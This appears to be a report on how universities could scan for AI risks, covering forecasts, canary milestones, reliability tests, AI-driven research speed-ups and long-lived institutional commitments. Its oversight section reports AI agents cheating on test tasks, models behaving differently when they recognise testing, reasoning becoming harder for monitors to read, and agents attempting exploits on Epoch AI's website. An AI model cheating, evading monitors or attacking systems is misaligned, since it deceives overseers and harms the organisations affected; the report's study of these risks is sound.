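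Two weeks later, he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems that do it faster. The table also includes an estimate from Paul Christiano, another guest that month. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this estimate from Patel's summary.

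| Person | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

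In the discussion itself, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. He doubts that better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and little new data, could produce ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will more likely than not be fully automated in 2027, and that many of current systems' limitations would then quickly disappear.

Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines to outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These are different events, so some of the disagreement about timing is about definitions. However, people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data also disagree. Bengio and colleagues found "little expert consensus" on which path AI progress would take until 2030. A scan's organisers cannot settle the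 matter by trusting the best forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

An average can be misleading when a panel's forecasts are split. If half the panel expects an effect in 2029 and the other half in 2045, the mean is 2037, a date that nobody on the panel believes. A university that plans for 2037 will be eight years late if the first group is right. The organisers should publish both dates and the reasons for them.

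The practical disagreement may be smaller than it appears in the table. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan either way. Even a 20 per cent chance within a few years is far too high for a planner to ignore.

### Well-known risks fail the novelty test

World leaders at a 2023 summit asked for the assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. So the idea that AI could help terrorists or escape human control would be familiar to almost any panel. It would normally be dropped under the conservation scan's 55 per cent familiarity limit, even though people still don't know how large these dangers will become, or when.

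The automation of AI research shows how badly the filter can work. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines, so a panel of AI researchers would have rejected the issue as old in both February and August 2026. Between those months, the estimated share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, which made the issue much more urgent.

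An issue-centred scan could have picked up the change. If Good was right, AI should do a growing share of the research, as it did at Anthropic. The research should then speed up, and METR found that it had, at least for well-defined tasks. The scanner should also look for other explanations. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies might need more automation just to maintain their current pace, in which case AI's rising share of the research would not mean an intelligence explosion was near.

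Other familiar issues have produced new signals. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to their models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Neither development would clearly belong on a yearly list of new issues.

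A novelty filter is still useful because specialist organisations already watch the best-known AI risks, and a university panel that spent all its time on them would add little. A university also still needs exploratory scans to catch gaps like the one in the 2022 *Horizon Report*. It could run both kinds of scan together by moving familiar issues to a watch list instead of discarding them. The panel could then look for new issues while someone else checked the old ones for signs of growth.

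### The case for slower change

Enthusiasts have often expected technology to transform education, but videodiscs, gamification and free online courses all changed universities much less than they hoped. People may now be overestimating AI in the same way.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) restate the best-known argument for slower change, and stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They argue that a new capability has little effect on the economy until organisations have reorganised their work around it, built the necessary infrastructure, and dealt with regulators and legal liability. Staff and the public may also resist. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. One can therefore consistently expect very capable AI soon and a slow transformation of society.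 Sarma and colleagues describe Narayanan and Kapoor's position alongside similar ones.

Some of the evidence for this view is getting old. In one experiment with early 2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI, although they thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. A Danish study found minimal effects on the labour market, but it covered only the period up to early 2024. But more recent evidence also gives the view some support. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Even Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

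People who expect faster change point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but user numbers are a poor guide to how deeply organisations have changed. Their stronger argument is that more capable systems could learn on the job and solve many of the problems organisations face in introducing them, though this depends on abilities that current systems mostly lack. One would also expect productivity gains to be delayed even if a technology eventually transforms the economy, so the productivity figures so far can't settle the question.

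AI progress in 2026 is strong evidence against the view that AI was decades away from solving major problems in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about adoption. That argument still gives a university good reason to doubt that a jump in AI test scores will empty its campus the following year. The argument is weaker where adoption doesn't depend on slow institutions. Students can use a chatbot without permission, criminals don't wait for regulators, and AI companies can quickly adopt their own models for research. Mathematics departments also have to respond to hundreds of new AI results, whether or not their universities have adopted the technology.

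Slow adoption makes scanning more useful, because a new capability can give years of warning before its main effects. But universities also respond slowly. A university that needs six years from deciding on a new degree to producing its first graduates would still be late if employers took five years to adopt the AI that made the old degree obsolete.

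## What would a scan have to capture to be useful for AI risk?

A university can benefit from slow adoption only if someone there knows which new AI capabilities to watch. Developers announce far more than a scanning team can follow. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to pick out the few that matter most, which they call canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

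They wanted to fill a gap between forecasting and measurement. Researchers who ask experts to predict dates learn how much the experts disagree, but not why, or what would change their minds. Projects that track progress in AI follow many indicators without working out which ones matter most to society.

### Finding the canaries

The organisers begin with an event that worries them and ask experts what currently prevents it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise them to ask people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into human-level AI but can describe what today's methods fail at, and a psychologist can describe human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each of these limitations becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. A canary is either a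 milestone with many outgoing arrows or a bottleneck, a milestone that must be reached before something important can be.

The first illustration is election manipulation. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns or fake accounts, and ask what technical limits hold them back. One answer might be that voters stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language software, child language and evolution would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs. Sentiment analysis, which means detecting opinions and feelings in text, might be a canary, or early warning sign.

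This example is hypothetical, but the obstacle it describes was real, since chatbots were easy to spot in 2021 and are now fluent. Sentiment analysis would still have been a poor early warning sign, because software could already do it fairly well and large language models then acquired many language skills together, with no clear order to monitor.

The second illustration is high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about what current methods lacked. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, so it shows what the method produces without a group of experts arguing over the arrows. They found three candidates:

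- representing the separate parts of an input so that a system can recombine them, which they thought would underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and update old knowledge
- using concepts that are not directly visible in a scene, such as number or intention

These candidates have a mixed record. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, so either it acquired the first ability or mathematical reasoning doesn't need it. An outsider would have had no obvious score for determining which was true, or when the ability was acquired. Flexible memory was a better choice, since Patel still listed basic learning among the weaknesses of AI models in 2026. Models also still miscount objects in pictures. They became excellent at mathematics while struggling with parts of the other two abilities, so a university that waited for all three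 would have waited too long.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that experts will be unsure about many arrows, and that new research can add arrows that change which milestones count as canaries. The graph is also less reliable for more abstract events. A bad graph could draw attention to the wrong research, and developers could use a good one to decide what to work on next. Some canaries may also appear too late for anyone to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold for choosing canaries because they would rather watch a few too many than miss something large. The organisers have to know which event they are worried about before they start, so the method suits an issue-centred scan better than an exploratory one.

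### A graph that ends at a university

The issue about AI tutors is concrete enough for a small graph. The steps and probabilities here are invented for illustration.

```
     1. AI tutors answer first-year
        questions reliably
          |                  |
          v                  v
2. Tutors cost less     3. Students stop
   than problem            going to
   classes                 problem classes
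          |                  |
          v                  v
     4. University cuts problem classes
                    |
                    v
     5. Doctoral students lose
        paid teaching
                    |
                    v
     6. New lecturers have little
        teaching experience
```

The first milestone affects cost because a university has to pay staff to check an unreliable tutor. It is also a canary because it has two outgoing arrows and everything else depends on it. The fourth milestone is a bottleneck, but it is a poor warning because it is the university's own decision.

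Suppose each arrow has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the arrows are independent, and either low costs or empty classes would be enough to make the university cut the classes. Each route from the first milestone to the fourth then has a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7), and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.51², or 74 per cent. Two more arrows lead to the inexperienced lecturers, so the chance of reaching that outcome is 0.74 × 0.49, or about 36 per cent. If the university waits until it has cut the classes, the chance rises only to 49 per cent, and most of the lead time has gone.

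The graph also shows where the university could intervene. The university could let tutors take over problem classes and still pay doctoral students to teach something else, which would remove the arrow between the fourth and fifth steps.

### Capability: best and reliable performance

The word "reliably" in the first milestone matters because most AI tests measure how often a model gets a question right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer easy questions correctly every time. It used 544 prompts, in families of four closely related questions. One question was how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every prompt six times.

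They used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would be right on 16 tries in a row, four for each prompt in a family. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six right answers give 100 per cent, but five give only 5 ÷ 15, or 33 per cent. The family's score is the product of the four prompts' results, so one mistake can cut it by two-thirds.

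| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right much more often than the 70 per cent or so expected if its mistakes were spread at random (0.978¹⁶), because they were concentrated on a few prompts. But failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in the family, so a lecturer who checks a tutor on one question can't assume that it will answer a slightly different version correctly.

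About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. An AI tutor is therefore likely to be less reliable in engineering, where students bring diagrams, than in a subject taught through text.

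A model's reliability can also depend on its reasoning effort setting. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but it hardly changed on visual tasks. A company could sell a cheap tutor that runs on a famous model at low effort, and the model's published score would then be misleading.

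These results can also make AI look worse than it is. A prompt was eligible only if at least one of a handful of models had already got it wrong, so the test covers easy questions that are unusually hard for AI. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original prompts correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed those that more than one of their four human testers missed. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. The test didn't require people to be right 16 times in a row, so it doesn't show that good models are less reliable than people.

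Scanners should still record the most that AI can do, because one success may be enough for a criminal or a mathematician. METR times paid programmers on a set of tasks, then measures how long a task AI can complete. Its headline figure is the length of task, in programmers' time, that a model completes about half of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Once a model reaches the limit of a test, the test may not show that its successor is better.

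An index that combines many tests stays useful for longer than a single test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization gave six models, including two at the top of its index, some of its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

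A university could copy that approach cheaply. It might take 50 questions from last year's problem classes, including some with diagrams, write three variations of each, and use them all to test any AI tutor it is thinking of buying.

### How much AI research AI does

AI research is close to being an early warning for everything else, because faster research could bring forward many effects at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: the share of the company's research and development led by Claude (an estimated 26 per cent in August 2026), how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power.

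The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and those ratings may be wrong about who led a piece of work. It also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the work that Claude now leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For a larger gain, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead, or do useful work that nobody had time for.

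METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is a more direct measure, but an uncertain one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

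Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

Public wording can also mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

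The news also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

Surveys of how much faster AI makes a company's own staff are weaker evidence still. METR (2026) criticised one at Anthropic for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even an accurate answer would be hard to interpret, because estimates differ on how much staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually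 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead guesses that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. If staff were four times as productive, AI research would be far from doubling its speed by Anthropic's estimate, but almost there by Redwood's.

A university should therefore record the whole range from 1.1 to 2.9, along with the dates of the evidence and of publication. It can do little with the difference between 1.9 and 2.0.

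### Oversight, incidents and misbehaviour

Being able to oversee AI systems matters to a university as soon as it gives an agent access to student records or research data. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. The institute has found no full replacement for reading that reasoning.

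This makes figures on misbehaviour harder to trust. Suppose agents misbehave in 4 per cent of tasks and a monitor catches three-quarters of these cases, so the university sees a rate of 3 per cent. If a new agent misbehaves in 6 per cent of tasks but the monitor catches only 40 per cent of them, the visible rate falls to 2.4 per cent. A committee that saw only the visible rates would think the new agent was safer.

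Controlled tests avoid part of this problem because the testers know what to look for. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

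The large differences between models are more useful than the exact rates, because ordinary tasks differ from the ones in the test and models may behave better if they recognise that they are being tested. To illustrate the difference, a university whose agents handled 50,000 tasks a year would have 400 cases of cheating at 0.8 per cent and more than 31,000 at 62.8 per cent, though neither number should be expected in practice.

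Reports of real incidents don't have that weakness, but they have no reliable denominator. In October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website during an evaluation that another company was running. Epoch AI published a report on the incident, but other victims might not have. If the number of such reports doubled next year, the cause could be a rise in dangerous agents, in agents of every kind, or in organisations' willingness to admit a problem. A scanner learns more from the first incident of a new kind than from the total. The Epoch AI incident is a useful signal because it affected an organisation that wasn't running the test.

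### Adoption, price and access

Revenue is a fairly good sign of adoption because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. But a few large customers can account for much of growth like this. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) repeats a *Financial Times* figure that 6,000 of Anthropic's customers spend at least $100,000 a year. Revenue also doesn't count students who use free versions.

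The title of that article points to a second problem, that the model in the headlines may not be the one most people use. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is faster and lighter than Gemini 4 Neon, did much worse in both the reliability test and Gray Swan's test of cheating. A university should record the scores of the models its staff and students have access to, and note who can afford better ones.

Usage reports give more detail. Anthropic (2026) used Claude to classify anonymised conversations from November 2025 by how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was personal, educational or work. The ten most common tasks, out of more than 3,000, made up 24 per cent of the sampled conversations on its website, and use varied widely between countries. The data cover one company's customers, among whom programmers are over-represented. For the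 AI tutor issue, attendance at problem classes would be a better indicator, and the university can collect it every week.

### Law and outside evaluation

New rules can speed up an issue or stop it. For universities, decisions by education regulators and accreditors may matter more than laws about AI, as the cases of the London School of Innovation and Maestro University show. A scanner should note whether each rule is proposed, in force or actually enforced, because the press tends to give proposals as much attention as laws.

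Outside evaluators can report on things that only the company would otherwise describe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

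The number of evaluators is a poor measure of how much the public will learn. For each evaluation, a scan should record what the evaluators could see, what the company removed and who paid. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models.

| What to record | Where to find it | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Kelly and colleagues' online leaderboard; Epoch AI's index | As new models come out |
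| AI's share of AI research | Anthropic and METR | Irregularly, most recently in September and November 2026 |
| Oversight | UK AI Security Institute; evaluators' reports | Irregularly |
| Incidents and misbehaviour | Gray Swan's tracker; victims' own reports | Tracker launched in December 2026; incidents at any time |
| Adoption, price and access | Anthropic's usage reports; the university's own records | Every few months; weekly or each term |
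| Law and outside evaluation | Regulators' registers; AI companies and their evaluators | As decisions are made |

Most of these sources depend on a few companies and could stop being published at any time. A university should save a dated copy of each figure, or it won't be able to tell later whether a number changed because AI changed or because the publisher altered the method.

### What an entry needs besides a description

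A finance committee has no particular reason to read an entry that doesn't name a decision it affects, and none of the entries on the Cambridge and Columbia list does. An entry such as "AI tutors take over first-year problem classes" is much more pressing if the committee is about to approve 20 small teaching rooms.

A scan has to assess the severity of a harm separately from its reversibility. A bad AI tutor could harm a whole year's results, but the university could bring back human teachers the following autumn. If a department stops training doctoral students to teach, the damage grows more slowly but takes longer to repair, because training new teachers takes years. Publishing a method for making a pathogen more dangerous can't be reversed.

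Lead time is useful only relative to how long a response would take. Six months' warning is ample for changing an exam but almost useless for planning a building. Each entry in the scan should therefore give both the lead time and the response time.

A probability range shows how uncertain the panel is. As with dates, a single average can hide disagreement. More research would probably help a divided panel more than one whose members roughly agree. The panel can use the dissenting members' reasons to decide what to research, and a later panel can use them to see who was right.

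### How averages hide severe issues

Suppose a panel scores two issues from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for impact. In the first, AI tutors replace problem classes, which costs £2 million. In the second, an attack by AI agents closes the university for most of a term, which costs £150 million.

| | Tutors | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 8 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 6.5 | 5.5 |
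| Likelihood × impact | 40 | 10 |
| Actual chance over five years | 50% | 2% |
| Expected loss | £1 million | £3 million |

The tutors rank first whether the organisers average the scores or multiply them, although the expected loss from the attack is three times as large. This is because the attack would cost 75 times as much, but its impact score is only twice as high. Expected loss may also understate the problem, since a university that can't survive a £150 million loss can't offset it with later years without an attack.

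In practice, the panel wouldn't know the actual chance. Suppose 17 of 20 members put the chance of the attack at 0.5 per cent and the other three put it at 20 per cent. The median is 0.5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of £750,000, while the mean is 3.4 per cent, which gives about £5.1 million. The choice of average changes the expected loss almost sevenfold, and neither average shows whether the three are security specialists or habitual pessimists.

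Waiting won't settle the argument either. The chance of five years without an attack is 99.5 per cent if the majority is right and 80 per cent if the minority is right, so five such years would favour the majority's view by a factor of only 1.24.

A separate severity list would keep the panel from dropping such issues. Before the main scoring, each member privately names any issue whose worst plausible outcome would kill people, close the university or destroy something irreplaceable, ignoring how likely that outcome is. If at least three of the 20 members name an issue, it stays on the list regardless of its main score or how familiar it is. The panel can remove it later only if it writes down why.

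To keep such a list from filling up with far-fetched disasters, anyone who nominates an issue should have to draw its causal graph and point to at least one signal. The panel could also limit the list to five entries, so that adding one to a full list means removing another. Some entries may still be false alarms, but Cremer and Whittlestone advise tolerating some, and checking five entries a year takes little work.

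The list should distinguish danger to the university from danger to the world. A biology department that publishes a hazardous method may do great harm to other people and very little to its university. Members who think only about the institution's budget would leave this risk out.

### A model entry

The attack by AI agents would belong on the severity list, and a complete entry for it might look like the one below. The first signals in it come from the sources already described, but the panel's estimates, the costs and the contract are invented.

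| | |
|---|---|
| **Issue** | Criminals use AI agents to enter the university's network and destroy its records and connected backups. Teaching, pay and exams stop for at least 30 working days. |
| **Signals in favour** | AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website in October 2026. The best models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. |
| **Signals against** | The agents in October were taking part in a safety evaluation and were not working for criminals. Security staff can use AI to find weaknesses first. |
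| **Severity** | About £150 million for the university. Much lower for the outside world, unless attackers obtain hazardous research. |
| **Reversibility** | Teaching could restart within a term. Research data with no offline copy would be lost for good. |
| **Lead time** | Perhaps four months between the release of a new capability and a version without effective safeguards. Changing the main IT supplier would take two years. |
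| **Probability by the end of 2031** | 0.5% according to 17 members, 20% according to three. |
| **Dissenting view** | The three think AI makes it almost free to search thousands of university systems for one weak point. The others expect defenders to gain at least as much. |
| **Affected decision** | A ten-year contract, due for signature in 2028, to put student records, payroll and research storage with one supplier. |
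| **What to watch** | Misbehaviour and hacking ability of cheap models; delay before downloadable models catch up; attacks on other universities. |
| **Next review** | June 2027, or within a month of a similar attack on any university. |

Given the lead times, the university can't wait for a clear warning before it changes its supplier. It could make offline copies of its most important data much sooner. If these cost £1.5 million over five years and would halve the loss from an attack, saving £75 million, the expected saving would exceed the cost if the probability of an attack in that period were above 2 per cent.

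The majority's estimate is well below 2 per cent and the minority's is well above it, so the panel can do without a precise probability. It still needs to find out whether the three members in the minority have a good reason to think the risk is at least four times as high as their colleagues do. It could start by asking the university's security staff to let an AI agent look for a way into the university's systems.

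## Which university decisions last long enough for a scan to matter?

A university that hears of a threat two years before it signs a ten-year IT contract can choose another supplier, but it can do much less if it hears a month after signing. In general, a signal helps only if it comes early enough for the university to decide on a response and carry it out.

A governing body can reject a proposal quickly, so a warning the day before it votes on a new building can still change the vote. The length of the commitment then matters more than how early the warning comes, because a longer commitment leaves more time for something to go wrong. If a new technology has a 5 per cent chance each year of upsetting a given commitment, the chance that this happens at least once is 14 per cent over three years, 40 per cent over ten and 79 per cent over thirty.

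### A new degree, from proposal to first graduates

Starting something new takes much longer. Suppose that in January 2027 a scanner finds good evidence that engineering firms will face a large shortage of people to test AI-produced designs from January 2031, which gives the university a lead time of four years. The table compares four responses, assuming that the university takes two years to approve a new degree and one year to approve a new module.

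| Response | Approval | First students start | First students finish | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree | January 2029 | September 2029 | June 2033 | 6 years 5 months |
| Three-year degree | January 2029 | September 2029 | June 2032 | 5 years 5 months |
| One-year master's | January 2029 | September 2029 | September 2030 | 3 years 8 months |
| Final-year module in an existing degree | January 2028 | September 2028 | June 2029 | 2 years 5 months |

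The module and the master's pass the test. The three-year degree would produce its first graduates 17 months after the shortage began, and the four-year degree 29 months after. The degrees could still be worthwhile, since later graduates would benefit if the shortage lasted 20 years. But a slow response helps only if the demand lasts, and by 2033 AI might be testing the designs as well as producing them.

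Two years is an assumption, though probably a realistic one for many universities. Beard and colleagues write that changes to programmes, assessment and policy typically take several years to approve. UK universities must also publish details of assessment early under rules from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of Universities*, a HEPI essay collection, Wendy Hall and Giles Carden describe how difficult it is to speed up change while keeping quality checks rigorous. None of these writers measured how long approval takes.

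A university can gain time by approving courses faster. If it approved the three-year degree in one year instead of two, the first students would finish in June 2031, only five months late. A scan would have to give an extra year's warning to save as much time. However, slow checks protect students from badly designed courses, and applicants choose a degree partly on its published details, so it is safer to speed up approval for single modules than for whole degrees.

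### The main long-lived commitments

The lengths below are rough and vary between countries and institutions.

| Commitment | Typical length | Cost of reversing it | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree programme | Five or six years to the first graduates, then often decades | Moderate: the university must teach current students to the end | AI does the work that graduates trained for |
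| Permanent academic post | 30 years or more | High: redundancy, or a long wait for retirement | Students leave the subject, or AI changes how people do research in it |
| Doctoral admissions | Three to six years per student | Low before an offer, high afterwards | Fewer academic jobs; AI solves the problems students train on |
| Building or campus | 40 years or more, with major refits | High, unless the rooms are adaptable | Teaching moves online; laboratories need robots instead of benches |
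| Long-dated debt | 20 to 100 years | Depends on interest rates | AI-based competitors reduce fee income |
| Endowment policy | Yearly review, but some investments are locked up for ten years | Low for listed shares, high for private funds | A crash in technology shares; a donor's chosen subject disappears |
| Research priorities and laboratories | Five to 20 years | Moderate to high, because equipment is specialised | AI speeds up some stages of research and not others |
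| Secret records | 30 to 100 years | Impossible once someone has copied and read them | Quantum computers break today's encryption |

### The fall in computer science

Demand for a degree can change quickly. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the number of students in four-year computer science programmes at American universities rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024. Universities hired staff and put up buildings to teach them, but in 2025 the number fell to 206,442.

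Enrolment in computer and information science kept falling in autumn 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows it down 12.4 per cent at four-year institutions, 12.3 per cent at two-year institutions and 10.4 per cent among graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent.

Graduate programmes had already shrunk by 14.0 per cent in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. With this year's preliminary fall of 10.4 per cent, they have shrunk by about 23 per cent in two years.

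Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put joblessness among recent computing graduates at about 7.1 per cent. AI may be one cause, since large technology companies now use it to write more of their code. But part of the joblessness comes from the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom, and advertisements for software jobs on the site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

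The decline in graduate numbers has other likely causes too. Michigan Public (2026) attributed the previous autumn's decline partly to a drop in international students after federal policies disrupted the visa process. For autumn 2026, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also points to affordability and limits on federal loans for graduate study. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7 per cent across all subjects, so computing can't account for all of the decline.

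Some of the students missing from computer science may be studying similar things under another name. In 2025, San Diego was the only University of California campus where the number of computer science majors did not decline, and the only one that had launched an AI major, according to GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. The National Student Clearinghouse found that students nationally were moving towards applied, data-focused and health programmes that autumn rather than leaving science and technology altogether. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that the economist Jacob Light, who analysed more than 50 million course sections, regards the fall as a warning sign but not as proof that AI caused it.

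What a university should do next depends on the cause. Computer science enrolment also fell sharply after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, and later recovered. If this is another cycle, a university that closes its department will need it again within a few years. But a university that waits for a recovery will keep paying for places it can't fill if employers permanently need fewer programmers. A scanner could learn more by counting domestic students separately, adding AI and data science majors to the total, and checking whether graduate unemployment falls once the smaller classes graduate.

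### Permanent posts

Staff numbers are harder to change than courses. MarketWatch reports that several computer science departments hired quickly when interest peaked around 2023 and now have more instructors than they need. Departments that relied on temporary teachers can let them go, but Brian Rosenberg, a former college president, told MarketWatch that with full-time tenure-track staff "you're kind of stuck".

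Someone who gets a permanent post at 35 may hold it until the late 2050s, and no one can usefully forecast student numbers that far ahead. A scan can still help a department decide what kind of person to hire. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) report that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They propose that departments stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and pay more attention to talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work. A department that ignores this change could hire someone for a skill that AI already has and then employ them for 30 years. A person who can teach several subjects and has changed research field before is probably a safer choice than a narrow specialist, though a department of only generalists would lack depth.

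### Doctoral admissions and the mathematicians' survey

A university can change its doctoral intake quickly. In November 2026, Dartmouth College cancelled admissions to its mathematics PhD for 2027–28, a few weeks before the application deadline. The mathematics staff learned of the decision on 6 November, according to a Chinese news report, 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026). The programme normally takes seven to nine students a year. Dartmouth promised current students to honour their five years of funding.

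Each intake is therefore a five-year commitment, even though the college makes admissions decisions every year. An unnamed Dartmouth professor estimated the cost at $500,000 or more per student, so admitting eight people would commit the college to at least $4 million. The basis for the estimate isn't clear.

AI may have contributed to Dartmouth's decision, but other explanations are at least as strong. The college cited a review of the department. *It Is a Small Math Program* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that the college was also trying to cut $50 million in spending. The unnamed professor mentioned AI's growing ability in mathematics, but also weaker federal support for theoretical research and a change in the college's priorities. Doctoral admissions at 55 American research universities fell by 15 per cent in autumn 2026, which suggests a problem much wider than mathematics.

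More direct evidence about AI comes from early-career mathematicians. Three doctoral students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at about 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 69.9 per cent thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and that 76.3 per cent expected AI to make permanent posts harder to get. Because of AI, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans, and 8 per cent had decided to do so.

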